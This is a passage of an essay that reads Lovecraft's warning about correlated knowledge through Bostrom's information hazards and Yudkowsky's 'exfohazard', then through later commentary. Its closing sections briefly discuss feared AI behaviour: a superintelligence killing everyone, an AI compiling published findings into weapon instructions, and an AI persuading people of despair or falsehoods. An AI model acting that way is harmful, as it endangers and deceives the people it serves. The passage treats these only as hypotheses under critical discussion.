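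Bostrom also points out that technical fields draw on one another. Someone building a biological weapon would use data and techniques from virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, although most people in those fields have other aims. As in Lovecraft's warning, dissociated knowledge comes together with terrible results, but here the result is a weapon rather than a terrifying revelation, and the people who built it may be delighted with it.

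Bostrom calls a third kind of combination an ideological hazard, in which information leads somebody astray by interacting with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. In his example, Bob does whatever a certain scripture commands, but doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. If someone tells him what the scripture says, this true information leads him to harm himself. Thurston would deny that he is in Bob's position, since he thinks the facts alone horrify him. But a critic could reply that they horrify him only because he believes human life must matter to the universe in order to matter at all. If that belief is false, the opening paragraph describes an ideological hazard, and correcting the belief would remove much of the harm.

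In the comments on Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020), a summary of Bostrom's paper, a reader asked whether several ideas could be hazardous only in combination. The post's author replied that they could, in a sense, and gave the example of nuclear physics, where some discoveries might have been almost purely beneficial if others had not followed. But the author preferred to call each discovery a hazard from the start, because there was always a chance that the others would follow.

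That works fairly well when someone can guess what the pieces might add up to. It is much less useful for Thurston's forecast, which doesn't indicate which facts are dangerous. Every fact would have to count as slightly hazardous, but the same post warns against applying the label to a whole field, such as biology, without a specific reason.

### "Infohazard" and "exfohazard"

Bostrom's definition covers both the ending of a novel and the design of a bomb, and people who use the term have disagreed about whether it should. Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a simpler scheme in a 2020 lecture, which Liu and Writer summarise in *Can Knowledge Hurt You?* (2025). It has three classes:

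- **Direct hazards** harm the person who knows them by their very nature, like something online that a reader wishes they had never seen.
- **State-of-mind hazards** harm the knower only under some further condition. A spoiler hurts only someone who wanted to read the book.
- **External hazards** let someone harm people more generally, through malice or incompetence. In the 1990s somebody anonymously published a simpler way to make fentanyl, and illegal laboratories used it to produce far more of the drug.

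Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wanted separate words for information that people would prefer not to hear for their own sake and information that endangers others. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the example of a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Someone who knew it might well benefit, by conquering somewhere or selling the secret, but society would much rather that nobody knew. Yudkowsky thought "infohazard" should mean only the first kind, such as a spoiler that a reader might pay a penny to avoid. The word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from that unusual case, and he didn't want them attached to the more mundane problem of dangerous secrets. After trying "sociohazard" and a commenter's "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for the second kind.

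One commenter objected that people in biodefence do use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, that the narrow sense is quite uncommon, and that those who use the word in their work should be allowed to keep it. Convergence Analysis had called the narrow use a mistake two years earlier. "Exfohazard" has since caught on a little, and GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the subject, lists three later ones with a form of the word in their titles. Course notes from the Future of Humanity Institute's *Differential progress* observe that people also sometimes apply "information hazard" to the information itself, although Bostrom defined it as the risk.

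Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" is the better one to use, since he coined the term and others follow his usage. But Yudkowsky's distinction between information that harms the person who learns it and information that person can use to harm others is still useful. A warning lets people decide whether to risk harm to themselves, but it doesn't stop someone who wants a bomb design.

The opening paragraph is about infohazards in Yudkowsky's narrow sense. Thurston expects people to suffer from what they themselves learn, and he doesn't mention enemies or misuse. In Sandberg's scheme this looks like a direct hazard, and Liu and Writer classify Lovecraft's terrors that way. The story gives some reason to call it a state-of-mind hazard instead. Old Castro, the imprisoned cultist, knows more about Cthulhu than Thurston does and eagerly awaits its return. The same truth fills Thurston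 with despair and Castro with hope, which suggests that the harm depends partly on what each man already cared about.

The story contains exfohazards, though they are peripheral. The cult is waiting to set Cthulhu free, so its members' knowledge endangers everyone else. A new dark age would also hurt people who had never learned the terrible truth, including anyone born during that age. That harm would come from how people frightened by the truth reacted, and others can influence those reactions.

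### Madness, flight and other responses

Thurston foresees only madness or flight as responses to dangerous knowledge, but Bostrom lists several others, beginning with doing nothing. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may be so large that people still invest too little in it, even after accounting for the hazards. They can also tolerate a risk, insure against it, cut funding for a line of research without banning it, or present a finding carefully.

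He is wary of suppression. Secrecy often serves the people who keep the secrets, and clumsy attempts to suppress information attract attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Thurston's own experience should have taught him this. His great-uncle's locked box puzzled him until he thought to try the professor's key ring, yet he puts everything he found in another box.

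When people are harmed by knowing only part of the truth, as with some ideological hazards and in markets where one side knows more than the other, Bostrom recommends giving them more information. If Thurston is like Bob, more information might help him too, perhaps from meeting people who accept their cosmic insignificance and still enjoy the spring. It would help him less if he has simply had bad news, just as the dying mother in Bostrom's example would not feel better for hearing the details of her son's death.

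Even so, Bostrom doesn't assume she would be better off not knowing, since she may want to change her will. Some moral theories also hold that a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of important facts about what she cares about most, however contented she feels. Thurston calls ignorance merciful because it spares people distress, but he doesn't consider what else knowing the truth might be worth to them.

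Bostrom ends by describing two policies without choosing between them. The first is to ask, with the help of outsiders, which fields of knowledge should be promoted, left alone or even impeded. The second is to defend free inquiry without exceptions. He notes that perhaps the strongest argument for the second policy is itself about an information hazard, because people who saw convenient exceptions to truth-seeking might stop respecting it elsewhere.

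He insists that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge. Lovecraft provides an example, probably unintentionally. Johansen and his shipmates opened the door on the island because they had no idea what was behind it. They could have learned this from the notes in a professor's files in Providence, though they might not have believed them.

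## How later writers have used the passage

According to the Claremont Review of Books, the first sentence of the opening paragraph is Lovecraft's only entry in *Bartlett's Familiar Quotations*. Writers who quote the rest of the paragraph have used it to explain his philosophy, complain about computers and argue about AI, but hardly any of them favor the ignorance that Thurston calls merciful.

### A statement of human insignificance

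The Claremont reviewer quotes the whole paragraph and thinks Lovecraft perhaps never expressed his views better. In the reviewer's reading, Lovecraft wanted to convey both "cosmic indifferentism", his own name for cosmicism, and the idea that most people can't handle such a hard truth.

Lovecraft himself held a milder version of the second idea, so Thurston's forecast can't be attributed entirely to a frightened character's state of mind. Woodward's *Terrifying vistas of reality*, an Aeon essay that also quotes the whole paragraph, reports that Lovecraft was an atheist who approved of religion for most people. Lovecraft wrote that it kept their conduct orderly and gave them "an emotional satisfaction they could not get elsewhere".

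Lovecraft's own life does not fit the forecast well, though. He claimed in a 1922 essay that he had first considered this outlook at the age of 13. He died at 46, and in the roughly thirty years between he neither fled from science nor stopped working. Woodward thinks that writing stories gave him a sense of meaning and some relief from the universe he believed in. The forecast that "we" shall go mad or flee includes no exception for the few who can bear the truth, though Lovecraft might have replied that he was one of them.

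Woodward also attributes to Lovecraft the view that real knowledge is impossible because human minds are too limited to comprehend higher reality. That is hard to reconcile with the paragraph, where the danger is that the sciences will succeed. Thurston doesn't understand everything about Cthulhu, but by comparing dates he comes to understand enough to be miserable.

According to Oldstyle Tales, the philosopher John Gray treats the paragraph as the thesis statement of cosmicism, and says that science might end by finding the universe to be "a lawless chaos". His reading has a similar problem, because facts about a lawless chaos would have no reason to fit together. In the story, Thurston can match Wilcox's fever to the landing in the Pacific only because Cthulhu's waking caused the fever.

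Gray is more persuasive about the horror. In *H.P. Lovecraft Invented a Horrific World to Escape a Nihilistic Universe*, he accepts that people are marginal in the universe but sees no intrinsic reason why this should horrify anybody. He adds that a true misanthrope would find it liberating.

### A dark age caused by computers

The title of *New Dark Age* (2018), by the artist and writer James Bridle, repeats the last three words of Lovecraft's paragraph. Robertson mentions in *James Bridle on why technology is creating a new dark age*, an interview for The Verge, that the book refers to Lovecraft.

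Bridle's dark age has almost the opposite cause to Lovecraft's, in which people learn too much and flee from the knowledge. Bridle describes people who understand less even though they collect more information than ever. Robertson's example is p-hacking, in which researchers sift large amounts of data until they find a publishable result. Easy access to information was supposed to deepen their understanding, but it led to unreliable findings.

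Searle's *The Flash Crash of Reality*, a review of the book, opens with Lovecraft's whole paragraph, followed by the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that people would forecast every stable process and control every unstable one. Both men expected the pursuit of knowledge to succeed, though only von Neumann was hopeful about the result. The review describes ways it has disappointed people. For example, travellers have died after trusting satellite navigation over their own judgement, and the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has halved every nine years since 1950.

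Bridle wonders whether the whole world has had a flash crash, like the sudden and often unexplained collapses of prices on stock markets. The results would include rising inequality, mass surveillance and environmental damage. Bridle blames these on "a general inability to perceive the wider, networked effects" of what people and companies do. This is very close to the mind's inability to correlate its contents, but Bridle thinks it is ruining people, whereas Thurston thinks it protects them.

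Bridle comes closer to Thurston's view on climate change, perhaps the best real example of separate sciences combining into a frightening picture of humanity's position. Bridle told Robertson that the threat is so horrific that people find it hard to think about, so they insist that it is manageable or not real, and argue about the figures instead of acting. That is a kind of flight, which gives Thurston some support. But Bridle's answer is to describe the danger as clearly as possible, because people who can't face a threat won't do anything about it. Thurston can treat silence as kindness only because he assumes that nobody could do anything.

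Searle doubts how much clear thinking will achieve without politics. He ends by suggesting that in a new dark age people might become humble again, giving up the hope of controlling everything but still finding joy and wonder in being alive. This differs from the dark age predicted by Thurston, Lovecraft's narrator, who can no longer enjoy even the spring.

An essayist in UnHerd (2026) quotes the paragraph's final choice between madness and flight, and thinks Lovecraft anticipated the culture of the early 2020s. The essayist changes the island to a "placid Eden of ignorance", which brings back the God Lovecraft had left out. The essayist also notes that many of Lovecraft's characters respond to the monsters by trying to summon them, so madness and flight aren't the only choices even in his own stories.

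### Was Lovecraft against science?

An essayist at Human Progress, a website that champions technological and economic progress, reads Lovecraft as warning against dangerous knowledge. The essay starts from the "shoggoth" meme, a drawing of a Lovecraft monster in a friendly mask. As Farrell (2023) explains in *Shoggoths amongst us*, the meme is about something alien behind a chatbot's pleasant manner, not about dangerous knowledge. The essayist then quotes all but the first sentence of Lovecraft's opening paragraph, calls him an anti-Enlightenment figure, and says the "unmistakable moral" of his writing is that the most profound knowledge should remain unknown.

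*At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel published in 1936, gives the essayist's case some support because its narrator makes a recommendation, unlike Thurston, who makes a forecast. The narrator says that people must leave some of the earth's "dark, dead corners" alone if mankind is to be safe.

The other main piece of evidence that Lovecraft was hostile to learning is weaker. In a 1933 essay, he argued that machines had become so productive that there would never again be enough work for everyone. The Human Progress essay calls this a Luddite sentiment, but Lovecraft concluded that government should abandon laissez-faire economics, not that people should give up the machines. His wider politics were elitist, which is a good reason to dislike them, but they don't suggest that he despised knowledge. The Claremont review describes his wish for rule by an elite chosen for its intelligence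 and expertise, and quotes a late story about an alien utopia whose voters have to pass educational tests.

The case for Lovecraft as a friend of science rests mostly on his letters and essays. Woodward traces his materialism and atheism partly to scientific writers, among them T. H. Huxley and the German biologist Ernst Haeckel. According to the Claremont reviewer, Lovecraft argued that when something appears to break the laws of nature, people have not yet understood the science. His later stories increasingly follow this rule. In "The Colour Out of Space" (1927), investigators test the residue of a thing that fell from the sky. They find no known metal in it, and neither heat nor chemicals affect it. They can't explain it, but Lovecraft presents their methods as the right way to find out what it is.

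Woodward concludes that Lovecraft embraced scientific rationalism in life but warned against unbridled research in his fiction. This seems right, and the two attitudes are fairly easy to reconcile, because Lovecraft trusted science to discover the truth but doubted that the truth would do people any good. In a 1918 letter quoted in The New Republic's *H.P. Lovecraft's Philosophy of Horror*, he rejected Christianity as untrue and was just as scornful of the belief that humankind leads cosmic evolution. He called people "the miserable denizens of a wretched little flyspeck". The Human Progress essay is right that he lacked the Enlightenment's optimism, but he shared its trust in evidence.

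### Fear of AI and fear of knowledge

The same essayist applies the paragraph to Yudkowsky, who has campaigned to stop the development of superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, so governments must outlaw the race to build one. The essayist finds the parallel with Lovecraft almost perfect. In this reading, the island is people's ignorance of how to control such a machine, AI, like Lovecraft's sciences, has so far harmed them little, and a ban would be the flight into a new dark age.

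Whatever the merits of Yudkowsky's proposed ban, the parallel with Lovecraft fails because the catastrophe Yudkowsky fears doesn't require anyone to learn anything. It would kill a farmer who had never heard of AI along with the engineers. The danger in his argument is ignorance, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to build a machine that cares about people, and a discovery that solved this problem would be very welcome. The timing also differs, because Thurston's dark age begins when people panic after the revelation, whereas Yudkowsky wants a ban early enough to prevent the disaster.

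The essayist's reply to both men has the same weakness. It begins with Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The physicist David Deutsch objects that every white ball reduces the number of black ones left, because new knowledge also provides new defences. An asteroid, for example, is fatal only to a species that can't deflect it. This reasonably answers worries about what technology can do, though it doesn't show that the defences will arrive in time. It doesn't answer Thurston, who fears an unbearable truth, because being able to deflect asteroids wouldn't make that truth any easier to bear.

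Liu and Writer avoid confusing knowledge that harms the person who has it with knowledge that endangers others. Their video script mentions Lovecraft's maddening terrors, without quoting the passage, as fictional examples of the first kind, alongside a Monty Python sketch about a joke so funny that people die laughing. They call real hazards of this kind "relatively rare". They classify knowledge that would make a rogue AI easier to build as an exfohazard, because the danger is to everyone else.

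The script also contains a true story that resembles Thurston's detective work. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. The second public edition omitted a few sentences from the first, which described how certain products of fission slow down further fission, an effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and learned from it that the effect mattered enough for the Americans to hide it.

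Readers could therefore learn something from the two public texts together that they could not learn from either alone, as Thurston did with the newspaper and his great-uncle's papers. But the Soviet researchers had no reason to despair at what they had worked out. It was useful to them, which is why it worried the Americans. This episode suggests that Lovecraft's paragraph is only partly helpful for thinking about AI and dangerous information. It describes how harmless facts can combine into something dangerous, as could happen if an AI system assembled published findings into instructions for a weapon. But it presents the danger as falling on the person who combines the facts, rather than on the people they could be used against.

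Some recent writing about AI borrows Lovecraft's outlook but not his point about scattered facts. The conference paper *Cosmicism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a "cosmicist" approach to AI in place of one centred on human beings, and suggests that making AI conform to human values may prove inadequate as systems grow more complex and autonomous. Cosmicism is an odd basis for this proposal, because if human values have no standing in the universe, a machine's values have none either, and the outlook gives nobody a reason to prefer an AI that serves something else. Caddy (2026), in *Have we unleashed a cosmic horror with AI?*, starts from the film *The Thing*, about an alien organism that imitates people until they can no longer trust one another. The fears Caddy describes are of AI itself, which seems unknowable and perhaps indifferent to us, and a person could share them without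 having learned any dreadful truth.

### A machine that connects the facts

Like Lovecraft, Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, worries about what knowledge could do to the people who learn it. His 2024 article in The Blaze, *HP Lovecraft, prophet of AI doom*, quotes the whole paragraph. Taking seriously its first sentence, that human minds are too small to correlate what they contain, he asks what would happen if people built a "silicon mind" that could. It might, he suggests, make a convincing case that everything that makes life seem worth living is a comforting delusion. Stokes distinguishes this from the more common fear that such a machine would kill everyone. He worries about an AI "that makes us not want to live anymore".

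This fits the passage much more closely than the comparison with Yudkowsky does, because the victims suffer from what they come to believe. It also removes the two obstacles that, in Thurston's account, have protected people so far, because a machine that had read everything would not be confined to one specialty and could compare far more facts than any person can hold in mind.

The result wouldn't necessarily be horrible. If Swanson's discoveries are any guide, a machine that compared every scientific literature with every other would mostly find things like fish oil as a treatment for cold fingers. Stokes suggests that an AI that achieved remarkable things without any of our sources of meaning would be a kind of proof that we don't need them. But a calculator adds without enjoying it, and that doesn't show that a mathematician's enjoyment is a delusion.

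A convincing case may also be false. Stokes, who is a Christian, says he would regard such an account of the universe as a lie. If he is right, the danger is a machine that is good at persuading people of falsehoods. That is a serious worry, but it is not Lovecraft's, and it isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which covers only true information. People deceived by a machine need someone to show them the error, but Thurston can't be helped that way because what he has learned is true.

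Stokes suspects that people who think they have accepted a random universe would be the first to give up. He offers no evidence for this, and Lovecraft, who held much the same view from boyhood, is a counterexample. Thurston dismisses the cheerful Theosophists in a similar way.

Stokes is "already resolved to disbelieve" the machine, even if apparent scientific miracles support it. This could be sensible if he has strong independent grounds for his faith, since a clever argument for a false conclusion is still wrong. But deciding beforehand that no evidence will count is also a small, private version of the flight from knowledge that Thurston predicts. Stokes himself seems uneasy about it, admitting that he isn't certain of anything and that he dreads finding out.
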